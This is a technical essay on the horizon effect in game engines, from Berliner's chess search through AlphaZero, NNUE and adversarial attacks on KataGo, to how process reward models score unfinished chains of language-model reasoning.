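Overlap probably explains Beal and Smith's result. A recapture or an escape from check is often the only good move, so a program that already extends those lines gains little from the extra computation of the singularity test. Counts on test positions also do not measure how many games a program would win. ChipTest's successor, Deep Thought, also used the extensions, as did Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. In 2009 the program Stockfish adopted a form that needs less computation. It tests only moves that an earlier search has marked as good, and the chess programmer Larry Kaufman thought this was apparently the main reason for that version's large gain in strength.

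Null moves are a more direct way to look for threats. The program lets the side to move pass, which is illegal in chess, and searches the opponent's options with the extra turn. If White passes and Black can then give checkmate, White is facing a threat that a list of captures would not show. Standing pat similarly scores a position as if the side to move did nothing.

Don Beal used null moves to build a generalised quiescence search, published in 1989 and revised in 1990. A rule based on captures has to be written for a particular game, but a program can test the effect of passing in any game where players take turns. The test fails in zugzwang, where passing would be better than any legal move. It also detects only threats already on the board. In Berliner's position, the program would have to try c4 before a pass by White could reveal the danger to the bishop. It would also have to try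 Black's other quiet moves, which brings back much of the computation that a capture search avoids.

### Berliner's forecast and what happened

Berliner saw two ways to stop programs from pushing threats past the depth limit. One was to apply the same rules on both sides of the limit. The other was to record each threat found in the main search and look for it again in the quiescence search. He chose the first and wrote a program called CAPS-II to try it.

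Such a search cannot consider every legal move, or it would never finish. Berliner worked out that a tree with no depth limit comes to an end only if each position leads on average to fewer than one further position:

Σ i·P(i) < 1

Here P(i) is the probability that the program examines exactly i moves from a position. CAPS-II did not get that far. Its effective number of moves at each ply was between 1.5 and 3, so its trees still grew with depth. Berliner usually let it search to ten plies, twice the depth of the best programs of the time. It solved some deep tactical problems that those programs could not, but played weak chess overall.

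Berliner's thesis also predicted that programs whose computation grows exponentially with depth "will never attain the Master level of play". There was good evidence for this view at the time, because programs that examined only selected moves had beaten those that examined every move and did little evaluation in the annual computer tournaments.

That changed within a few years. Slate and Atkin switched to searching every move, and their program won the world computer championship in 1977. Belle, built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, then became the first program with a Master rating. Its hardware could examine 30 million positions in three minutes, which was enough to search every line to eight or nine plies in the middle of a game. By Berliner's own estimate that two more plies take 20 times as long, going from five plies to eight or nine needs roughly 90 to 400 times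 as much computation. (Heath and Allum date Belle's rating to 1980 and its world title to 1983. Marsland has the two dates the other way round, which fits the list of championships.)

In 1989, Deep Thought reached a rating of 2500, the level at which a human player can hope to become a grandmaster. It combined fast hardware with singular extensions, which varied the search depth with the position, as Berliner had said a program should. But the extensions were added to the exhaustive search that Berliner had wanted to replace. Belle had reached Master level before Hsu's group introduced singular extensions. It is hard to say how much the extensions contributed to Deep Thought's higher rating, because Deep Thought was also much faster than Belle.

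Berliner also changed course, and by 1985 he was one of the developers of Hitech, which had special circuits for generating moves. Dr. Dobb's credits the program to Berliner, Carl Ebeling and Murray Campbell, who later helped invent singular extensions. Marsland counts Hitech among the master-strength programs.

In the later essay *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style*, Berliner judged that the thesis program had probably not even been a Class D player, a level well below the median for tournament chess. Berliner still defended programs that use plans and chess knowledge, but argued that every plan needs a search to find what can go wrong. Berliner estimated that in one endgame, a program would need 20 pages of specially written code to judge the position correctly without searching. Searching about 20 more positions would probably have settled the question.

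## What learned value networks fixed in game engines and what they still miss

Berliner was comparing search with chess knowledge that a programmer writes by hand. A program can also learn to evaluate positions from the results of games. Suppose White usually loses after its bishop retreats to b3 and Black can trap it with c4. A program trained on those games may learn to score such positions low without searching c4, so its score at the horizon reflects some of what lies beyond it.

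To learn this way, a program needs an evaluation function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a rule for changing them. The function is often a neural network, which passes a description of the position through layers of simple calculations and outputs a score.

### Learning from the next prediction

A game has one result but many positions, and the result alone does not show where the loser went wrong. Temporal-difference learning learns more from each game by comparing successive predictions. If a program estimates a player's chance of winning at 60% and then at 30% one move later, the earlier estimate was probably too high, so the program lowers it.

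Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a backgammon program that learned by this method. Let Y(t) be the network's prediction at ply t. At each ply, the program changes the weights by

α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), with k running from 1 to t

α sets the size of the change. The gradient, ∇Y(k), is the direction in which changing the weights raises the prediction for position k fastest. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the real result replaces Y(t+1).

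Suppose the predictions in a very short game were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, and the player then lost, which counts as 0. With λ = 0, each prediction moves towards the next one and the last moves towards the result, so 0.5 rises a little while 0.6 and 0.3 fall. The result therefore affects the early predictions only over many games. With λ = 1, all three predictions move towards 0.

TD-Gammon learned by playing both sides, starting from random weights. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program trained on expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and the new program played better than any earlier program. In a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, version 2.1 lost by one point. Robertie estimated that BKG, Berliner's backgammon program from the 1970s,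 would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against players of that class.

TD-Gammon needed very little search to do this. Because of the dice, each ply of backgammon has several hundred possible continuations, and even version 2.0 looked only two plies ahead. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver argue in *KnightCap* that a chess program, by contrast, cannot judge tactics reliably without deep look-ahead. Their program therefore applied the learning rule to the position at the end of the best line its search found, instead of the position on the board.

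In Berliner's bishop position, the first search ends after 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 and returns −1. Once White has played e5 and lost the pawn, the next search returns −3. The rule would treat the 2-point drop as an error in the earlier score and lower the scores of similar positions, but only through features the evaluation already contained. KnightCap used a weighted sum, as Shannon had, so if it had no feature for a bishop short of safe squares, the rule would adjust the weights of whatever other features were present.

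KnightCap began with only piece values and played people and programs on an internet chess server. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master, in 308 games over three days. Baxter and his co-authors usually ignored a rise in the score if KnightCap had not predicted the opponent's move, so that it would not learn to count on blunders. KnightCap's search already prevented short-term tactical errors before any learning took place. The gain in rating therefore came mainly from better judgement of quiet positions, and is weak evidence on whether learning reduces horizon errors.

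### Training on the final result

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, given only the rules. Of the three games, Go had been the hardest to write an evaluation function for by hand. Plaat notes that nobody had found heuristics that worked, so programs had to learn what to look for.

AlphaZero's network has two outputs. The value V predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The policy p gives each legal move a probability, which tells the search what to try first. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt the system as an open-source Go program. They write the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss, in a form equivalent to this:

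J(θ) = (V(s; θ) − z)² − Σ π(a) log p(a | s; θ) + c‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for the weights, s for a position from a finished game and z for the result of that game. The first term penalises the distance between the predicted and actual results. The second trains the policy to imitate the search, with π(a) as the share of search visits that went to move a. The third penalises large weights.

Suppose the player to move won 70 and lost 30 of the 100 training games that passed through positions the network cannot distinguish. The average result is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the squared error is smallest when the network's output, V, is also 0.4. V therefore estimates the value function of the program's own play. A position may be lost against the best reply, but if neither side found that reply during training, the network will learn to score the position as good.

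Training V on the final result resembles temporal-difference learning with λ = 1, which also moves every prediction towards the outcome. The main difference was scale. ELF OpenGo generated about 20 million games and surpassed the best human players after nine days of training on 2,000 graphics processors. An earlier version won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30.

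### How averaging weakens a single bad score

AlphaZero does not use minimax or quiescence search. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree one position at a time. Each addition is a visit and has four steps:

1. Start from the current position and choose moves down the tree. Favour moves with a high average score, and moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
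2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Score the new position with the value network.
4. Include that score in the average of every position on the path back to the root, reversing the sign for the opponent.

When the visits run out, the program plays the move that received the most. (Tian and colleagues call each visit a rollout, but the program takes the network's score instead of playing on to the end of the game.)

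A single overrated position at the horizon can decide the move in minimax, but its score makes up only a thousandth of an average over 1,000 visits. A high score also leads the search to explore the positions that follow, much as Greenblatt's program searched past the end of its best line. If the network scores those later positions correctly, the average falls and the search turns to other moves.

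*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a life-and-death problem, in which one player must keep a group of stones safe from capture. White can succeed by sacrificing three stones in the corner. After White's correct first move, however, the network gave Black a score of 0.99, close to certainty for the wrong side. The search gradually lowered Black's average score to −0.95. That average would result, for example, from one score of 0.99 followed by 99 scores averaging −0.97.

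The correction required a lot of search. The solver examined about 251,000 positions before it proved the answer, or 23,000 with a table that let it reuse local patterns. The correction also depended on the network scoring later positions more accurately than the first one. If a network makes the same mistake at every position in a line, averaging its scores will not reduce the error.

Averaging can also be slow to reflect a refutation. Suppose a move loses to one of 30 replies. Minimax gives the move that reply's score as soon as it has searched the reply, but an average stays high until most of the visits go through the losing reply. The policy matters because the search may not visit a low-probability reply for a long time.

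More search visits improve play considerably, even with a network of superhuman strength. When Tian and colleagues had their final network play against itself with twice as many visits on one side, that side won 80–90% of its games as White and 55–75% as Black.

### A fast network for quiet positions

Chess engines such as Stockfish kept alpha-beta search, which requires a very fast evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists AlphaZero's speed in chess as 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for the Stockfish of the time. A network as large as AlphaZero's would make alpha-beta search extremely slow.

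The solution came from computer shogi, where Yu Nasu introduced NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network. The network is small, and each move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can adjust its previous calculation instead of starting again. Nearly all leading engines for chess and its variants now use NNUE.

These engines still run a quiescence search before they accept a score, so the network mostly has to judge positions in which no important capture is pending. Its training data reflect this. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, set out a filter for choosing the positions. It drops a position if any of these is true:

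- A king is in check.
- The static score differs from the quiescence score by more than 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).
- The static score differs from the score of a full search by more than 70 centipawns.

In the earlier example, White's queen captures a defended knight. Just after the capture, the static score is +3 and the quiescence score is −6. The filter drops the position because the scores differ by 900 centipawns. Berliner's position after 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 passes the quiescence test because the static and quiescence scores are both −1. But a full search deep enough to find c4 and the loss of the bishop returns −3, a difference of 200 centipawns, so the filter drops this position too.

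An NNUE network filtered this way is trained on few positions with an imminent tactic. Like Shannon's formula, it measures lasting advantages and relies on the search to handle tactics. AlphaZero is trained without this filter, on positions drawn at random from its games, including some in the middle of an exchange.

Tan and Watkinson Medina tested their method in an engine for xiangqi (Chinese chess), using positions from 44,000 master games and 30,000 computer games. They report that noisy positions kept training from settling and could make the engine sacrifice pieces for no reason, but they give no measurements of this. Their main result is that the network gained about 100 Elo points, equivalent to winning 65% of games, over a hand-written evaluation that scores each piece by the square it stands on. They did not compare networks trained on filtered and unfiltered data, so it is unclear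 how much of the gain came from the filter.

A filter can also remove too many unbalanced positions. Tan and Watkinson Medina warn that a network trained only on level positions could give away two rooks and still score the game as even. They recommend that at least 40% of the data come from positions where one side is ahead by more than a pawn.

### Ladders and sacrifices

Ladders, the forced zigzag captures in Go, are a good test of a learned evaluation because the outcome can depend on a single distant stone. Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder positions and measured how often their network made a mistake on them during training. The error rate fluctuated widely, tending to fall for a while, rise when they lowered the learning rate, and then fall again.

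Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move generally reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, even late in training. In one game the program started a ladder that it had wrongly scored as favourable. Tian and colleagues suspect that this type of network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, memorises particular ladders instead of learning a general way to read them. The program still beat professionals despite this weakness. Its predicted value dropped suddenly in some of those games, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

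The network shows a different weakness on life-and-death problems. In one, Shih and colleagues found that its scores were inaccurate after the first and second moves of the solution but agreed with the correct result from the third move on. In another, it gave White 0.99 in a position that Black wins. The solution to that problem uses a rare technique in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays back into the empty space and captures in return.

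Sacrifices like this reverse the usual horizon error. The loss is visible immediately and the gain comes later, so a score that leaves out the eventual capture is too low for the player making the sacrifice. Shih and colleagues think the pattern was too rare in the training data for the network to learn it.

The solver proved each answer, so the network's scores were certainly wrong. But these seven problems don't show how common such errors are, because an amateur 6-dan player picked them for their interest from the 83 that had been solved. The network was also small and trained only on life-and-death problems, so a full-sized Go program might judge the same positions better.

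### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program, far stronger than any human player, that trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo by having it play against a fixed copy. This took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

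With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. If the capture were only slightly beyond the search's reach, about 2,400 times as much search should have helped more. More likely, the network misjudges the ring in nearly every position the search visits, so the errors do not average out.

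Training by self-play may explain this weakness. A normal opponent has little reason to play like the attacker, so KataGo's training would have included few games in which a ring was captured. Its scores could be accurate for games against itself but badly wrong against this opponent. As with Friedel's chess computers, a player who knows the weakness can steer the game towards it.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used just 32 visits. But after more training against the new network, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

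*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again, along with two others. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the results against attackers trained to beat each version.

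| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. Given at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo from the nine rounds usually beat the attacker it had trained against. But its training did not carry over to slightly different rings, which a person would find no harder to handle. The transformer result also counts against the idea that the fault comes from building up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause.

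They also found an attack that does not use rings. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason, but only in the current position, and the forbidden move comes later.

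### Look-ahead inside a network

A value or policy network produces its output in one pass, without playing any moves. It could do this by recognising familiar patterns or by representing future moves in its internal calculations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for representations of future moves in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine in the style of AlphaZero. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board.

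Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position, then measured how far the probability of the correct move fell. The square the player would move to on the third ply, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than its place on the current board would suggest. Replacing its activations in a middle layer had an average effect large enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect, measured in log-odds.

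Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple model to read the destination of the third ply from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when it read a copy of the network with random weights. But the 92% figure applies only to selected positions. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They also followed only the best line in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

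*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined how far ahead a network looks and whether it considers more than one line. Cruz found traces of future moves as far as the seventh ply, but they were faint at that distance and depended heavily on the type of position. In puzzles with two good first moves, disturbing the network's information about the later part of one line often made it more likely to choose the other. This suggests that the network evaluates more than one line. Cruz could not establish whether it was planning or applying sophisticated pattern matching.

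A network can also represent the right continuation and then choose a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) converts the output of each layer of the same Leela network into a choice of move and collects 8,648 puzzles in which a middle or late layer chose the correct move but the final output did not. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Jenner's methods showed that information about the later moves was present and still affected the output.

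Sandmann and colleagues traced much of the problem to a learned preference for safe play that grows stronger in the last layers. When they shifted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had missed but failed 129 that the original had solved.

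In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value output scored the position after the correct move better than the position after the policy's move. The failure therefore resembled the one in Berliner's bishop position, where the program could have scored the outcome of c4 correctly but never tried the move. The full engine found the solutions with enough search visits, but it needed more visits because the policy had given the correct move a low probability.

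A programmer could use a depth limit to work out how many delaying moves would push a given loss past it, but a learned score has no such number. In certain puzzles, Leela's network carries some information about a move seven plies ahead, while KataGo could rate a doomed group as safe until one move before its capture. The horizon now depends on how well training prepared the network for what follows a given position. Ordinary games may not reveal where it lies, since KataGo was beating the best human players while losing to a program that amateurs could beat.

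## What a process reward model's score on an unfinished chain means

A game program learns its value function from undisputed game results. Training a process reward model (PRM) requires a label for every unfinished chain, which has no result yet. Researchers have taken these labels from human judgement, sampled continuations and the outcome of the finished chain. The meaning of the trained model's score depends largely on which of these they used.

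### Human marks and sampled rollouts

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark the steps of mathematical solutions written by a language model. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 marks. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, point out that the annotators stopped marking each solution at its first error.

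A PRM trained on such marks outputs a number q between 0 and 1 for each prefix. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy

L = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

where y is 1 if the annotator accepted the prefix and 0 if not. As with AlphaZero's value output, the loss is smallest when the prediction matches the average label of the inputs that the model cannot tell apart. The score therefore estimates the chance that an annotator would find no error so far, and it does not forecast the final answer.

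Marking millions of steps by hand would cost too much, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced human annotators with sampling. A language model continues each prefix several times, and a program compares the final answer of each continuation, or rollout, with the known answer. If K of N rollouts are correct, the label is either K/N (a soft label) or 1 if at least one rollout is correct and 0 otherwise (a hard label). Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, estimate that the Math-Shepherd dataset took 35.6 million rollouts, based on 445,000 solutions with about ten steps each and eight rollouts per step.

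Suppose six of eight rollouts end correctly. The soft label is 0.75, with a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.15

Even if the true success rate is exactly 0.75, a second batch of eight rollouts would contain six successes only 31% of the time, and four or fewer about 11% of the time. Halving the standard error takes 32 rollouts. Li and colleagues object to treating such a ratio as an exact target, so they train on the number of successes and have the model predict how reliable its score is.

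Hard labels go wrong in other ways. If the policy completes a prefix correctly one time in ten, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, and the prefix is then labeled wrong. One lucky rollout is also enough to label a serious mistake as correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that trained PRMs got worse as the labeling rule required more of the eight rollouts to succeed. This is likely because a strict rule rejects sound steps in problems that the policy usually fails.

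A language model can also label a solution by reading it and judging each step. *The Lessons* combines this with rollouts and keeps a solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions passed, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

### Learning about steps from the final answer

The labelling method that needs the least compute copies the outcome of a finished solution to all its prefixes. Yu, Gao and Wang (2024) trained a value model this way in *OVM*. AlphaZero's value network learns from game results in the same way. A copied outcome amounts to a rollout label with N = 1. These labels are noisy, since the sound opening of a failed solution gets a 0, but training averages out the noise over many similar prefixes. The trained model estimates the value function of the policy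 that generated the training solutions.

Some recent methods try to work out from the final answer alone where a solution first went wrong. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, the model estimates, for each prefix, the probability p_t that the first t steps contain an error. Training combines these estimates into one number for the whole solution:

P = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α)

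For estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and α = 0.2, the weights are about 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95, so P ≈ 0.87. A plain average would give 0.4. When the final answer is wrong, training raises P, mostly by raising the estimates for the prefixes that already look worst. It also raises the estimate for a sound opening somewhat, but lowers it again when the same opening occurs in solutions that end correctly.

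The seemingly simpler option of setting P to the largest estimate failed because the model learned to output almost zero until the last step, and then a high number if the answer was wrong. This satisfied the training loss, since the complete solution is one of the prefixes, but it turned the PRM into an outcome reward model.

### The same prefix under two policies

A label made from rollouts depends on the model that writes them. Take the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which is 210. A flawed prefix gives the average of the 20 numbers as 10, when it is 10.5. A weak policy multiplies 20 by 10 and answers 200 every time. A strong policy usually checks the result by pairing 1 with 20, 2 with 19 and so on, finds the conflict and corrects it. With invented but plausible counts, the labels might be:

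| Prefix | Human mark | Strong policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average given as 10 | wrong | 7 of 8, or 0.875 | 0 of 8, or 0 |
| Average given as 10.5 | right | 8 of 8, or 1 | 6 of 8, or 0.75 |

The flawed prefix has the same text in both columns, but its label is 0.875 under the strong policy and 0 under the weak one. With hard labels, the strong policy's data would mark the wrong average as a correct step. The strong policy's soft labels for the two prefixes differ by only 0.125, about one standard error, so a PRM trained on them would learn little about the mistake. The weak policy's labels show the mistake clearly, but they would be far too pessimistic about a chain that the strong policy will finish.

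Zhou and colleagues measured this dependence by having six small language models each continue the same prefixes eight times. Averaged over many prefixes, the six models showed similar trends. On individual prefixes they agreed only moderately, and models of similar ability agreed more than models far apart in ability. Zhou and colleagues then trained one scorer that gave most weight to the weakest model and another that favoured the strongest. The first was better at choosing among answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the second was better at choosing among answers from a stronger 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The result is what the example would predict, though the test covered only two policies.

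### Where the horizon lies

Unlike a chess search, the rollouts used to label a prefix continue until they reach an answer, unless they hit a length limit first. Zhou and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens for the prefix and its continuation together. The trained PRM scores a prefix without rollouts. It receives only the question and the prefix, and has to infer the rest from similar prefixes in its training data. Its horizon is therefore the end of the prefix, just as a value network's horizon is the position on the board.

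Training can still give a process reward model (PRM) some information about steps the chain hasn't reached. If sound plans that lead into long arithmetic often failed in the training data, the PRM can learn to score such a plan lower before the arithmetic begins.

A chain can fail after a high score without a horizon error. Suppose a PRM trained on rollouts gives a prefix 0.75 and the chain then ends in a wrong answer. If new rollouts from that prefix succeed three times in four, the score was accurate and this chain was one of the expected failures. If only one in ten succeeds, the prefix probably contained a fault, such as a wrong formula, whose consequences the score did not reflect. This second case resembles Berliner's trapped bishop, where a little more play would have exposed the problem.

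A PRM trained on human marks needs a different check. Its score of 0.75 applies to the text already written, so a new mistake in the next line does not make the score wrong. The mistake matters only if the system was using the score as a forecast.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (2024) is a common test of whether a PRM can judge the text already written. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and people have marked the first faulty step in each flawed solution. The PRM must identify that step or report that there is none. The PRM's F1 score is here the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a model that approves everything scores low. On the hardest problems, from a set called Omni-MATH, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels correctly judged about 95% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones,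 for an F1 score of 7.7.

*The Lessons* uses this test and best-of-8 selection, in which a PRM picks one of eight complete answers, to compare PRMs trained on four different sets of labels. All four PRMs started from the same 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
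| Rollouts, new dataset | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, new dataset | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human marks, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human marks were by far the best for finding errors, and they used the least data. The best-of-8 results differ by less than two points, and none of the four PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which reached 66.2%. The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions. In those rows, the judge's labels were better for finding errors, while the rollout labels were slightly better for choosing answers.

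Unlike the other test, best-of-8 counts only the final answer, so rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step doesn't improve a PRM's result. *The Lessons* examines such solutions separately. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels found the faulty step in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on human marks found it in 38.2%. Four other published PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, where the answer usually appears, in more than 40% of solutions, so their scores seem to have depended more on the answer than on the reasoning.

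How to combine the scores of several steps also depends on what a score means. If each score is the chance that one step is correct, multiplying them gives a sensible overall score. But if each score is a policy's chance of eventually succeeding from that point, and it is 80% after each of three steps, the chance at the end is still 80%, while the product is 51%. As this reasoning predicts, *The Lessons* reports that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, and that the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on judgements of steps.

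Training on final answers with the weakest-link rule, without any marks on steps, improved error detection. On the Math-Shepherd solutions, with the same starting model as in the table, *The Weakest Link* reports an average F1 of 40.2, against 27.8 for rollout labels. This is still well below the 56.5 achieved with human marks.

General language models can also take the test when prompted to criticise each step. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the PRMs available when ProcessBench appeared often did worse than these prompted models, especially on problems harder than those in the PRMs' training data. By early 2025 the best PRM in *The Lessons* had reached 78.3, but OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9.

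*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists several similar benchmarks. MR-GSM8K and MR-MATH also test whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, Big-Bench Mistake does the same for logic puzzles, and MR-Ben covers seven fields, including medicine and programming. PRMBench instead classifies the error in each step. A test that ends at the first error cannot show whether a PRM would detect a later correction.

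### Whether a chain can recover from an error

*The Weakest Link* states a rule called error monotonicity. Let e_t be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. Then

e_{t+1} ≥ e_t

A chain that contains an error will still contain it however the chain continues, because writing another line does not remove an earlier one. Researchers disagree about whether the error also determines the outcome.

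Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, assume that it does. They define a wrong state as one from which the chain can no longer reach the correct answer. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t enters a wrong state when all earlier steps were right. The score after t steps is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With a 10% risk at each of three steps, the score goes from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.73. No later step can raise it.

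Zhou and colleagues cut solutions off at several points and had six small models continue them. Early prefixes from solutions that had ended in a wrong answer made little difference to the models' success, but later ones reduced it sharply. This suggests that a mistake becomes harder to recover from as the chain goes on. However, looking only at solutions that ended in a wrong answer leaves out every chain that made an error and recovered.

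The assumption can also be useful in training when it is not strictly true. *The Weakest Link* tests this by replacing some of the sound training solutions with flawed ones that kept the label "correct". When a fifth of the sound solutions had been replaced, the average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. (These scores are higher than those above because this experiment used a different starting model and labelled whole solutions according to human marks.)

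But monotonicity often fails as a claim about outcomes. In *ProcessBench*, the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain a faulty step was 3.5% for the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% for the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A separate hand check in *The Lessons* also found that the share grew with difficulty. All of these solutions reached the right answer after an error, though not always by correcting it, since some errors don't affect the answer and others cancel out.

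Gan and colleagues built a PRM that allows for recovery. It estimates two probabilities for each step: b_t, that the step breaks a sound argument, and r_t, that it repairs a broken one. The probability v_t that the argument is sound after step t is then

v_t = v_{t−1}(1 − b_t) + (1 − v_{t−1})r_t

Suppose v is 0.9 and the next step contains an error, with b = 0.8 and r = 0.05. The score falls to 0.185. If the step after that corrects the error, with b = 0.05 and r = 0.8, the score rises to 0.83. A model with r fixed at 0 would give 0.18 and then 0.17, so correcting the error would not raise the score.

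When Gan and colleagues fixed r at 0 during training and use, accuracy fell on all four of their tests. It fell most in beam search, from 72.2% to 68.9%, and by less than one point when choosing among complete answers. It makes sense that recognising repairs matters more for unfinished chains.

Gan and colleagues also found few public examples of repairs to test their model on, partly because of the usual labelling methods. The PRM800K annotators stopped at the first error, and *The Lessons* prepared its rollout data by deleting every step after the first one labelled wrong. Data prepared in these ways contains almost no repairs for a PRM to learn from.

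*The Weakest Link* concedes in an appendix that a later step can correct an earlier one. It proposes that a program represent the argument as a network of premises and conclusions, delete whatever the chain has retracted, and score only what remains. This proposal is untested, but it separates two purposes that people in the dispute tend to mix up. Someone checking a written solution may want to know about every error in it, but a system choosing which chain to continue should not penalise an error that the chain has already fixed.

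*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a prefix for making the rest of a reference solution more probable. It gives later steps more weight so that a model has time to explore and correct early mistakes.

### Scoring a prefix by how much it helps

Zhou and colleagues drop correctness as the target altogether. They define the gain from a prefix p, for a model s working on problem x, as

g_s(x, p) = q_s(x, p) − q_s(x, ∅)

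where q_s(x, p) is the model's success rate when it continues from p, and q_s(x, ∅) its success rate when it starts from nothing. If a weak model solves a problem in two of eight attempts unaided and in six of eight with the prefix, the gain is 0.5. A strong model that succeeds in seven of eight either way gains nothing from the same text.

For each prefix, Zhou and colleagues put the six models' gains on a common scale and averaged them. They then trained a scorer on 280,000 pairs of prefixes to give the more helpful prefix in each pair the higher score. Producing the labels took 6.72 million rollouts by models with 2 billion parameters on average. They estimate that the Math-Shepherd labels took 18.5 times as much computation.

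When choosing among complete answers, the new scorer was usually the best or close to the best of the methods compared. The researchers credit the use of gain instead of value, but the definition of gain alone cannot explain the result. Both prefixes in a training pair belong to the same problem, so they have the same unaided success rate, which cancels out when the scorer compares them. This leaves a difference in ordinary values, averaged over six policies. The averaging and the training on pairs are therefore more likely causes of the improvement than subtracting the unaided success rate.

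A helpful prefix can also contain a plain mistake. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples asks for a tangent line. The solution their scorer ranked highest has the right derivative, slope and equation, but its final simplification gives the constant as 3e/4 instead of e/4. This error was already in the text when the scorer ranked it.

### How a chain of reasoning differs from a chess position

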